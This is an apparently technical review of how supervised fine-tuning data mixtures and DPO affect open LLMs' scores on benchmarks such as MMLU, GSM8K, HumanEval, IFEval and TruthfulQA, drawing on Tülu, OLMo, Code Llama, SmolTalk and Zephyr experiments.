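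A simpler explanation is the format of the questions. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, distinguishes two ways of asking a multiple-choice question. In the lettered form, the prompt lists all the options and the model must produce a letter. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the scoring program picks the option whose text the model gives the highest probability, usually after correcting for length. Weak base models often fail at the lettered form while doing better than chance at the cloze form. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of the fifteen models in *OLMES* scored near chance in the lettered form but above chance in the cloze form. A later version of OLMo 7B began to handle lettered MMLU questions only after about 400 billion tokens of pretraining, although its cloze scores had already shown that it was learning the material.

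*OLMES* gives each base model five solved examples, tries both forms and keeps the better score. OLMo 7B scores 40.5 on MMLU with this method, 12.2 points above its score without examples. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduces a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, allows the same comparison for several other models. One table lists base scores with five examples, and another lists scores without examples before and after SFT.

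| Base model | Base, no examples | Base, five examples | After SFT, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 25.0 | 32.1 | 36.0 |
| OLMo 7B (original) | 28.3 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| JetMoE | 45.6 | 49.1 | 46.1 |
| OLMoE | 49.8 | 54.1 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 50.8 | 54.9 | 54.2 |

For the three weakest models, a better prompt with five examples recovers between half and two-thirds of the gain from SFT. For the three strongest, the prompt helps more than SFT does. This is good evidence that much of the MMLU gain comes from learning how to answer the question. The test is imperfect because nobody gave the fine-tuned models the same examples, which might have improved their scores too.

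Anything that lowers a model's score before fine-tuning makes the gain look bigger. This helps explain why SFT added 19.0 points to the original OLMo 7B's score but only 3.4 to that of the July 2024 version, which could already do the test.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain, however. OLMo 7B started close to Llama 2 7B on GSM8K (8.5 against 12.0) but gained only 7.0 points, while Llama 2 gained 22.0. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest two reasons why OLMo generally trails Tülu 2: Llama 2's pretraining data contained MMLU test questions, and the Tülu mixture was designed for Llama models. Only the second could apply to GSM8K. OLMo was also fine-tuned with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate for Tülu 2 7B, and a maximum example length of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. It is therefore unclear from these two runs how much of the difference comes from the base model.

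### New ability or better elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that the base model already has. *LIMA* (2023) made the best-known case that fine-tuning does little more than elicit. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. *LIMA* used just 1,000, written in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

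The amounts of training data make this plausible for factual knowledge. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that finds where a model's phrases occur in its training data, OLMo 2 32B saw about 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining and 1.6 billion in all of post-training, or roughly one post-training token for every 2,900 in pretraining. So little text can't teach a model much of what it needs for 57 subjects, though it could still teach a narrow skill.

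*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that *LIMA* and its successors reveal little about reasoning because they mainly tested chat, where changes of style can improve results considerably. The Tülu and OLMo results are better evidence about reasoning because they cover mathematics and code.

Unfamiliarity with the format is a weaker explanation for the gains on GSM8K than on MMLU, because the GSM8K prompt already contains eight solved examples with written-out reasoning and the scoring program takes the last number in the response. Llama 2 7B still rose from 12.0 to 34.0. OLMoE rose from 3.0 to 40.5, which its developers attribute to the mathematics data they added to the SFT mixture to make up for how little of it the model had seen in pretraining. Practice on similar questions probably explains much of these gains. Tülu 2's mixture includes GSM8K's own training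 questions.

These reports count a HumanEval coding problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model that could already solve a problem one time in three would nearly always get credit for it. SFT raises Llama 2 7B's score from 26.8 to 36.9, which means it does more than make fairly common correct answers more common. The base model may still have had a very low probability of producing some of the newly credited answers, and a formatting error can make all ten attempts fail.

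Such errors still depress the scores of much newer base models. In the 2025 comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B scores 48.5 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and 0.0 on HumanEval. A model that can solve nearly half of MBPP can almost certainly solve some HumanEval problems. If a later SFT stage only repaired the output format, the higher HumanEval score would still look like a large gain in coding ability.

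Limiting how much training can change the model is another way to separate the explanations. Ivison and colleagues repeated SFT with QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the base model and trains a small set of added weights. If a gain needs only a shift in format, a small update should produce most of it. The table compares the changes from the base model.

| Test | 7B, full SFT | 7B, QLoRA | 70B, full SFT | 70B, QLoRA |
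|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +8.6 | +7.0 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| GSM8K | +22.0 | +8.5 | +17.5 | +9.0 |
| BBH | +9.2 | +6.4 | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| HumanEval | +10.1 | +4.9 | +8.4 | +6.8 |
| TyDiQA | −4.8 | −2.0 | −9.0 | −1.7 |

The small update produces nearly all of the MMLU gain but at most about half of the GSM8K gain. That fits the evidence from prompts and suggests that a small net change can combine a gain and a loss. On BBH, QLoRA beat full SFT by about 3 points at both 13B and 70B, so full training may have damaged some reasoning ability while improving the way the models answered. The comparison is confounded because the QLoRA runs also used a higher learning rate, five passes over the data instead of two, and shorter examples.

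A related dispute concerns SFT data written by other models. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on GPT outputs copy their style but not their substance. Some of Wang and colleagues' own findings support this. Among their 13B models, the AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response, so the judge evidently gave higher scores to long and varied answers. The judge also rated the 7B Tülu model above a 65B model trained only on human-written data, by 48.6 to 43.4, although human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

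But style can't explain the code results, because programs either pass their tests or fail. A 13B model trained on the human-written mixture scored 25.0 on HumanEval, and adding three datasets with GPT-written answers raised the score to 35.9. In reply to the critique, Wang and colleagues argue that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers enough skills. They also concede that their models remained far behind the ones they imitated. The 65B Tülu model scored 49.4 on HumanEval, compared with 88.4 for ChatGPT. The two positions are compatible because the critique concerns narrow imitation data, especially when models are judged by chat preference.

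*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the shallow part of what a model learns in alignment, adds only that part to the base model, and compares the result with the fully aligned model. The shallow part accounts for much of the change, especially on safety and toxicity tests, but not all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that supporters of the hypothesis have made separate claims about how few examples a model needs, how few weights have to change, and how much prompting alone can do. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job.

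That criticism applies here too. Prompts and small updates reproduce most of the MMLU gain, so elicitation is the better explanation for it. They reproduce much less of the GSM8K gain, so learning is more likely there. These benchmark reports don't define what counts as a new ability, so they can't settle whether that learning added one or made an old one more reliable.

### Changing the base model

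In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues kept the SFT data the same and changed the base model. They trained Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further pretraining on code, on the Tülu 2 mixture and called the result Code Tülu 2.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Tülu 2 7B | Code Llama 7B | Code Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.8 | 50.4 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K | 12.0 | 34.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 |
| BBH | 39.3 | 48.5 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
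| TyDiQA | 51.2 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | 36.9 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval | not run | 73.9 | not run | 58.0 |

Ivison and colleagues report that Code Tülu 2 scores 70% higher than Tülu 2 on code and 20% lower on AlpacaEval, in relative terms, averaged over the 7B and 13B models. HumanEval rises by 32.0 points at 7B and 27.2 at 13B, and AlpacaEval falls by 15.9 and 14.8 points.

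Code Llama had nearly all of its coding advantage over Llama 2 before SFT. At 7B, its base model led by 31.9 points on HumanEval, and SFT added about 10 points to each model. Its deficit on MMLU shrank only from 8.0 points to 6.7. On GSM8K, the two models started with the same score and finished a point apart. At 13B, SFT raised HumanEval by 16.5 points on Llama 2 but only 6.4 on Code Llama, which had less room to improve.

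Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining in 2023, when they fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture. MMLU scores rose with the amount of pretraining text: 32.6 for OPT, 34.8 for Pythia, 44.8 for LLaMA and 49.2 for Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than the Code Llama comparison because the four models also differ in other ways.

The AlpacaEval drop appears avoidable even with a code-heavy base, since Meta's Code Llama-Instruct, fine-tuned with private data, scored 71.9 at 7B, close to Tülu 2's 73.9. Tülu 2's loss on TyDiQA also depends on the base model. The same data mixture lowered the score on Llama 2 but raised it on Code Llama by 3.5 to 5.0 points at all three sizes tested. English-heavy data therefore can't fully explain the loss on Llama 2, and the paper gives no other explanation.

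### The starting line has moved

The large gains of 2023 are a poor guide to what SFT adds to a current base model. Ettinger and colleagues tested several base models under one set of conditions in 2025:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 67.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH | 19.2 | 19.1 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval | 40.4 | 16.3 | 49.1 |
| Jeopardy | 70.9 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
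| Natural Questions | 36.7 | 37.4 | 32.6 |

Llama 2 7B scored 34.0 on GSM8K after SFT, while OLMo 3 7B scored more than twice that before SFT. The two reports may use different prompts, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

Part of the reason is that some of what SFT used to do now happens earlier. OLMo 3 included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, a late phase of base training that covered 100 billion tokens. The team chose among candidate mixtures by testing both the base model and how well it responded to post-training. If only 2% of the midtraining data were assistant-style text, that 2% would contain more tokens than all the post-training data of OLMo 2 32B. Comparing the OLMo 3 base model with its SFT model therefore leaves out some of what instruction data contributed. The gain from OLMo 2 to OLMo 3 doesn't isolate that contribution either, because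 the team also changed the pretraining data and much else.

Losses can also arise before post-training. On the two trivia tests in the last rows of the table, OLMo 3 7B scores 10.4 and 4.8 points lower than OLMo 2 7B. The 32B base models show smaller declines, of 3.8 and 2.4 points. Among the finished 32B assistants, OLMo 3.1 Think scores 30.9 on PopQA, a test of little-known facts, and OLMo 2 Instruct scores 37.2. Post-training may not explain that whole difference, because the newer base model was already weaker at recalling facts.

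Tülu 3's main tables leave out the base model, so they don't show whether SFT lowered any scores. Base scores borrowed from another report are not a reliable substitute. Ettinger and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B a BBH score of 63.0, compared with 67.9 or 69.7 for Tülu 3 8B SFT, but a difference in prompts could account for the apparent gain of 5 to 7 points. Both sets of weights are public, so outsiders could compare the two models directly, provided they give the base model solved examples instead of a chat-style prompt.

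## How the supervised data mixture moves individual scores

The gains and losses from SFT depend heavily on the training examples. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve instruction datasets and on two mixtures of them.

### Twelve datasets, one at a time

SuperNI and Flan V2 turn existing academic language tasks into instructions with short answers. CoT adds written-out reasoning to such tasks. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant conversations in many languages. In Alpaca, an early OpenAI model answered 52,002 general instructions, and GPT4-Alpaca replaces those answers with GPT-4's. Code-Alpaca applies Alpaca's method to programming.

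| Training data | Mean response (tokens) | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not run |
| SuperNI | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
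| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| Code-Alpaca | 68 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Tülu 1 mixture | | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The best single-dataset scores on the six tests come from five different datasets. Flan V2 gives the highest MMLU score but the lowest AlpacaEval score, while ShareGPT gives the highest AlpacaEval score but a poor TyDiQA score. SuperNI has the lowest average across the six tests. Only Self-Instruct, which was generated with the original GPT-3, lowered all five scores that have a base result.

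Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca offer the cleanest comparison because they pair the same instructions with different answers. Training on GPT-4's answers raised AlpacaEval by 41.2 points, GSM8K by 7.0 and HumanEval by 6.7, but lowered TyDiQA by 7.6. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may be due to the judge, which was also GPT-4, and its bias toward longer responses.

Some of the largest losses come from changes in how the model answers. After training on SuperNI, the 13B model's BBH score fell from 39.3 to 4.5 when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. The 7B model's score also fell sharply on these prompts, to 3.3, but when the prompt asked for the answer alone, it scored 37.4, above the base model's 32.2. The 7B model could evidently still solve the problems but no longer handled prompts that called for reasoning. This doesn't explain the whole loss at 13B, where the score for direct answers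 also fell, from 37.1 to 9.4.

TyDiQA shows a similar effect. Response length fits the results better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that models forgot other languages because most of the datasets contain little multilingual text. Open Assistant is multilingual, and it still lowered the score by 9.8 points. The three datasets with the longest responses lowered TyDiQA by 10 to 20 points, while SuperNI, Flan V2 and CoT, all with short responses, raised it. F1 scoring penalizes extra words, which would explain this pattern. Alpaca is an exception, since its responses are fairly short and it still lowered the score by 12.1 points.

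The coding results depend on how many attempts the test allows. With ten attempts per problem, as in the table, GPT4-Alpaca beats the specialised Code-Alpaca. With a single attempt, Code-Alpaca raises the score from 16.2 to 21.3 and GPT4-Alpaca lowers it to 15.1. General chat data may therefore have made the model's attempts more varied without making each one more likely to work.

The Tülu 1 mixture beat the best single dataset on GSM8K and BBH, came within 1.3 points of it on MMLU and HumanEval, and trailed it by 4.6 on TyDiQA. The only large gap was on AlpacaEval, where the mixture scored 14.0 points below ShareGPT alone. Mixing also limited losses. At 65B, training on ShareGPT alone lowered the TyDiQA score by 25.2 points, while the mixture, which includes ShareGPT, lowered it by only 0.2.

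These comparisons don't separate the effect of a dataset's content from the effect of its size. The mixture has about 491,000 examples, while the single datasets range from 15,011 to 210,311. Every model was trained for two passes over its data, so larger datasets also meant more training. With so few GSM8K questions, a difference of 4 or 5 points near the base model's score could also be chance.

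### How Tülu 3 chose its mixture

Lambert and colleagues started in 2024 with a Llama 3.1 model trained on the Tülu 2 mixture and looked for skills where it trailed the best models. For each skill, they gathered public datasets and generated new examples. They then built a separate mixture for each skill, keeping whichever data produced the best score on that skill and ignoring all other tests. The scores of these specialist models showed approximately the best results the available data could achieve.

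Next they combined the specialist mixtures into one and compared the result with the ceilings. They added or removed datasets where a skill lagged, removed test questions from the data, and cut down very large datasets. For example, they used 50,000 of the almost 22 million examples in OpenMathInstruct 2. A combined mixture can exceed a ceiling, because data for one skill can help another. The Tülu 1 mixture beat every individual dataset on two tests.

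| Category | Examples | Share of the final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge and text tasks | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% |

About 30% of the mixture is "persona" data. The team took short descriptions of people from a collection of about 250,000 and asked GPT-4o to write a problem that fits each one, such as a coding problem for a machine learning researcher. The descriptions were meant to keep the problems from becoming repetitive. GPT-4o also wrote the mathematics solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

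On an 8B Llama 3 model, replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with the new mixture raised the average score from 48.3 to 60.1. The gains were concentrated in the skills the team targeted. IFEval rose from 42.3 to 72.8, the safety score from 70.7 to 93.1 and MATH from 14.0 to 31.5. MMLU and DROP hardly changed, and TruthfulQA fell by 2.6 points.

RLHFlow SFT V2, a public model trained on Llama 3 8B, averages 56.0, which is 4.1 points below Tülu 3. It scores far lower on IFEval and safety but higher on GSM8K, MATH and TruthfulQA. Without IFEval and safety, RLHFlow's average would be 57.6 and Tülu 3's would be 55.5.

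### Removing one group of data at a time

After settling on the mixture, Lambert and colleagues trained four more 8B models, each without one group of data. The table gives each model's change in score relative to the full mixture.

| Test | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data | No persona data | No mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
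| PopQA | 29.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| BBH | 67.9 | −2.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 | **−12.1** |
| DROP | 61.3 | −2.0 | −1.9 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −1.4 | **−8.0** |
| IFEval | 72.8 | −2.7 | −1.8 | **−19.2** | −2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | **−4.9** | 0.0 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
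| Safety | 93.1 | +2.1 | **−18.4** | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average | 60.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

Each of the five large changes in bold affects a skill that the missing data was meant to train. Removing persona data lowers IFEval to 53.6, and removing mathematics data lowers GSM8K to 64.1 and MATH to 23.5. Removing WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, lowers AlpacaEval to 7.5, and removing safety data lowers the safety score to 74.7. None of the other 43 changes reaches 3 points, and only eight of them exceed the 1.8 points that seed noise could plausibly produce on a single test.

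Removing one group of data mostly didn't improve the other scores, as it should have if the skills competed for limited capacity in the model. Without the mathematics data, which made up more than a third of the mixture, the other ten scores fell by 0.2 points on average. Without the persona data, the other eleven rose by less than 0.1. At this model size and with this amount of data, most of the tested skills look separable.

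Removing WildChat, which makes up about a tenth of the examples, had a broader effect, lowering ten of the twelve scores, including BBH, DROP and IFEval. Lambert and colleagues describe this as a small but noticeable loss on most skills and attribute WildChat's benefit to the variety of its real requests. Most of the individual changes are within the noise, but the drop across most scores is some evidence of a general benefit.

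The team's claim that persona data improved every skill it targeted is too strong. Removing the persona data lowered HumanEval by 1.7 points, the same drop as removing the safety data, so the coding result could easily be noise. The team also writes that GSM8K fell without the persona data, but their table shows a small rise, from 76.2 to 76.8. Only the IFEval gain is clear, and it didn't carry over to unfamiliar constraints.

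### What a removal experiment can hide

Let S be the full mixture, A a group of data and f the score after training. A removal experiment measures

$$\Delta(A) = f(S) - f(S \setminus A)$$

Δ(A) is the drop in a benchmark score from removing data group A while keeping everything else the same. It can be close to zero even when A is useful, if another group B covers the same skill. Δ(A) + Δ(B) can therefore be much smaller than Δ(A ∪ B), the drop from removing both.

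Persona problems make up 219,940 of the 334,252 mathematics examples, but they appear to add little to the other problems. Removing them, along with the other persona data, had no clear effect on GSM8K and lowered MATH by 1.4 points. If the run without mathematics data removed all 334,252 examples, the other 114,312 problems account for most of the difference between that run and the one without persona data. The persona problems may still help when the other problems are absent.

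Removing data also shortens training, because each model makes two passes over the remaining data. This matters little for the mathematics run, where unrelated scores stayed nearly constant after a 36% cut. Each removal was tested in a single run at 8B. All four models stopped after SFT, so the losses might shrink in a finished assistant, because the later RLVR stage trains on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval-style prompts.

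The choice of base model can affect a score more than the mixture does, even on the skill the mixture targets. When Lambert and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the full Tülu 3 mixture, it scored 49.4 on MATH, compared with 31.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra mathematics pretraining, scored 56.4. Changing the base model raised the score by 18 to 25 points, while removing all the mathematics data changed it by 8.

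### Adding data to a smaller mixture

In 2025, Ettinger and colleagues took the opposite approach when designing the SFT mixtures for OLMo 3, adding one group of data at a time to a base mixture and training OLMo 2 models on the results. The table shows how each addition changed scores in the experiments for OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace.

| Data added | MMLU | BBH | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
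|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before) | 50.0 | 29.5 | 6.6 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | +1.4 | −4.8 | +1.3 | +12.1 | −8.6 | −0.3 | +12.4 |
| Mathematics | −0.1 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +9.6 | −4.9 | −0.4 | −7.7 |
| Code | +1.1 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +3.6 | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| Safety | +1.7 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −9.2 | +1.0 | −5.7 |
| WildChat | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +13.4 | −2.0 |
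| Flan | +1.9 | +5.5 | 0.0 | +4.6 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Science | +3.4 | −4.2 | +1.7 | +4.8 | −2.5 | +1.0 | −4.4 |
| Aya (multilingual) | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The targeted gains look similar to those of Tülu 3, but here adding data for one skill can lower scores on others. Every addition except the instruction-following data lowered IFEval, and safety data lowered HumanEval by 9.2 points, more than chance would normally produce on 164 problems. A likely reason for the difference is that a new group of data takes up a larger share of a small mixture, with less other data to offset its side effects. This remains a guess because the base models also differ.

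Instruction-following data raised GSM8K more than mathematics data did. One possible reason is that the model followed the expected answer format more closely. Experiments for the reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, support this explanation. They started with 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, a public set of long reasoning traces, and added up to 100,000 from another source. Adding persona instruction-following data raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 and MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1. Instructions about paragraph counts and word limits contain little of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so most of the MMLU gain probably comes from better-formed answers.

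The same addition lowered HumanEval by 10.4 points but changed MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, by only 0.8. A broad loss of coding ability should have affected both tests. The quality of the code data also mattered. Replacing the original code examples with a set from Nvidia's Nemotron project lowered HumanEval by 12.8 points and MBPP by 8.5.

Ettinger and colleagues found that each dataset helped on at least one of nine tests, a lenient standard, and included at least part of every dataset in the final Think mixture. They repeated the evaluation of 14 finished models three times, without retraining, and found an average standard deviation of 1.5 points on GPQA and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. By the usual calculation, two single GPQA evaluations would need to differ by more than about 4 points before evaluation noise alone became an unlikely explanation. The 2.9-point GPQA gain from adding Aya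 is below that threshold.

### Mixed training and training in sequence

Interference also depends on the amount and order of the data. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and chat data, separately and combined. They used the full datasets and random fractions down to 1/256.

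Chat ability appeared after about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly, while mathematical ability kept improving as the data grew. Coding ability varied erratically in the two smaller models and improved steadily only in the 33B model.

Models trained on the mixture generally beat models trained on one dataset when there was very little data, but usually did worse with the full datasets. The low-data comparison favours mixing, because a mixture of 1/256 of each dataset has more examples than 1/256 of one. The researchers also removed code and mathematics from ShareGPT, their chat data, to test whether those examples explained the benefit. The benefit with little data remained, and the disadvantage with more data shrank. They suggest that ShareGPT's code and mathematics differ in style from the specialised data and act as noise.

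Dong and colleagues then varied the amount of one type of data while keeping the other fixed. The ratio of specialised to chat examples had little effect on mathematics or chat scores, although coding scores fluctuated. They conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio.

The next table compares ways of using the full datasets. The first row shows three separate models, each tested on the skill it was trained for.

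| Training | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: HumanEval | 7B: MT-Bench | 33B: GSM8K | 33B: HumanEval | 33B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per model | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All data mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and mathematics, then chat with a few of both | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

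Mixing the data lowered GSM8K scores by less than 2 points at both 7B and 33B. HumanEval scores fell more, by 3.8 points at 7B and 7.9 at 33B, but with only 164 problems, the first drop is within the noise and the second only just exceeds it. At 13B, the mixture beat code-only training on HumanEval, 19.5 to 17.1. The evidence for conflict between skills is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

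Forgetting during sequential training is much clearer. At 7B, finishing with chat data left the GSM8K score 16.1 points below that of the model trained on mixed data. Dong and colleagues recovered most of this loss by including 1/256 of the code and mathematics data in the final stage.

Sequential training caused no such loss in a later experiment by Ettinger and colleagues. They trained an intermediate version of OLMo 3 Instruct 7B with and without an earlier round of SFT on reasoning traces. The earlier round raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains of 5.6 points on MATH, 4.9 on HumanEval and 3.7 on IFEval. Scores on AlpacaEval and BBH stayed the same. The Instruct data covers mathematics and code as well as chat, which may have protected those skills. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning traces from the effect of extra training.

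### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk on the same base model

Most of these experiments come from teams designing their own mixtures. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, instead compares existing mixtures under the same training settings. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 mixture and on SmolTalk, a public set of about 1.1 million examples that Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM2 models.

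Llama 3.3 70B labeled each example in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. By its labels, mathematics makes up 36% of Tülu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up about 10% of Tülu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. In Tülu 3, 95% of examples contain a single exchange, while 70% of those in SmolTalk contain several.

They also built TuluTalk by selecting 808,000 examples from both sources. They favoured examples whose prompts and responses the labelling model had rated as high quality, while keeping a range of tasks.

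| Test | Base model | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 46.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.7 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 57.4 |
| BBH | 46.5 | 39.1 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| IFEval | 12.5 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| MATH | 6.0 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Average of 14 tests | 41.7 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |

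(The paper's GPQA row repeats the scores of another test for every model, apparently by mistake, though its printed averages are consistent with different GPQA scores.)

The Tülu 3 report leaves out the base model's scores. Judging by these scores, the mixture greatly improves instruction following, mathematics and code, but lowers MMLU by about 2 points and BBH by about 7. The BBH loss depends on the mixture, since training on SmolTalk lowers the score by only 1.0 point. It may also depend on the prompt, since Lambert and colleagues used the same mixture and base model but measured a very different BBH score, 67.9 or more, for their own SFT model with written-out reasoning.

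Mixtures with different contents can give the same result. Tülu 3's larger share of mathematics gave it no advantage on GSM8K. Its 4-point lead on HumanEval is within the noise, and its lead on HumanEval+ is only 1.1 points. Nearly two-thirds of SmolTalk's lead in average score comes from TruthfulQA.

TuluTalk is 27% smaller than SmolTalk and averages 0.2 points higher, though that lead is too small to trust from single runs. The selection evidently removed many examples without harm. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but they did not test a random selection of the same size. The experiment therefore does not show that selecting by quality rating is what kept the average from falling.

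Smaller runs on the Tülu 3 mixture show that the amount of data matters for some skills. Training on about 100,000 randomly chosen examples produced about three-quarters of the full mixture's gain in average score, but GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval were each about 8 points lower than with the full mixture.

Selecting examples by quality alone also reduced task variety. In a trial with 80,000 examples, the share of information-seeking requests fell to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk, and HumanEval and IFEval scores were lower than those from both random subsets. Djuhera and colleagues added about 3,000 examples from underrepresented tasks to restore instruction following and coding. On Llama, GSM8K rose by 2.8 points and HumanEval by 2.5, but IFEval fell by 0.4. The HumanEval gain amounts to about four problems, so this is weak evidence that the added examples helped.

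### Why TruthfulQA fell as Tülu 3 grew

Lambert and colleagues also trained on subsets of their final mixture. More data improved the average and especially GSM8K, but it lowered TruthfulQA. The results of Djuhera and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B help to explain this:

| Mixture | TruthfulQA, about 100,000 examples | TruthfulQA, full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 50.8 | 46.4 |
| SmolTalk | 53.8 | 55.7 |

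Tülu 3 showed the same decline, but SmolTalk's score rose slightly as its data grew to more than a million examples, so the amount of data alone can't explain the decline. BBH scores also fell with more Tülu 3 data, from 42.3 to 39.1, and rose with more SmolTalk, from 42.4 to 45.5. The base model matters too, since on the much smaller SmolLM2 1.7B, the full Tülu 3 mixture scored 44.0 on TruthfulQA, a point higher than the subset.

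The removal experiments don't establish that any one part of the data lowers TruthfulQA. The persona data is the best candidate because removing it raised the score by 2.1 points, but a change of that size on about 800 questions could be chance. Removing the even larger mathematics group, which includes most of the persona examples, raised the score by only 0.3 points.

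## What preference tuning raises and lowers

In Tülu 3, preference tuning more than reversed the drop in TruthfulQA that came with more SFT data. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, which also rose in the other open recipes that tested it before and after DPO. The effect on other abilities is harder to establish because chat judges reward style as well as substance, and some early reports left out the scores needed for a comparison.

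### Zephyr's ablation and its missing baseline

DPO had been public for months without producing a clearly influential model when Zephyr and Tülu 2 appeared in late 2023. Lambert and colleagues credit the breakthrough to a lower learning rate. The released Zephyr model made one pass over its SFT data and three over its preference data. Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four other ways to see what each stage contributed:

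| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one pass | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the preferred responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, one pass | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, three passes (released model) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

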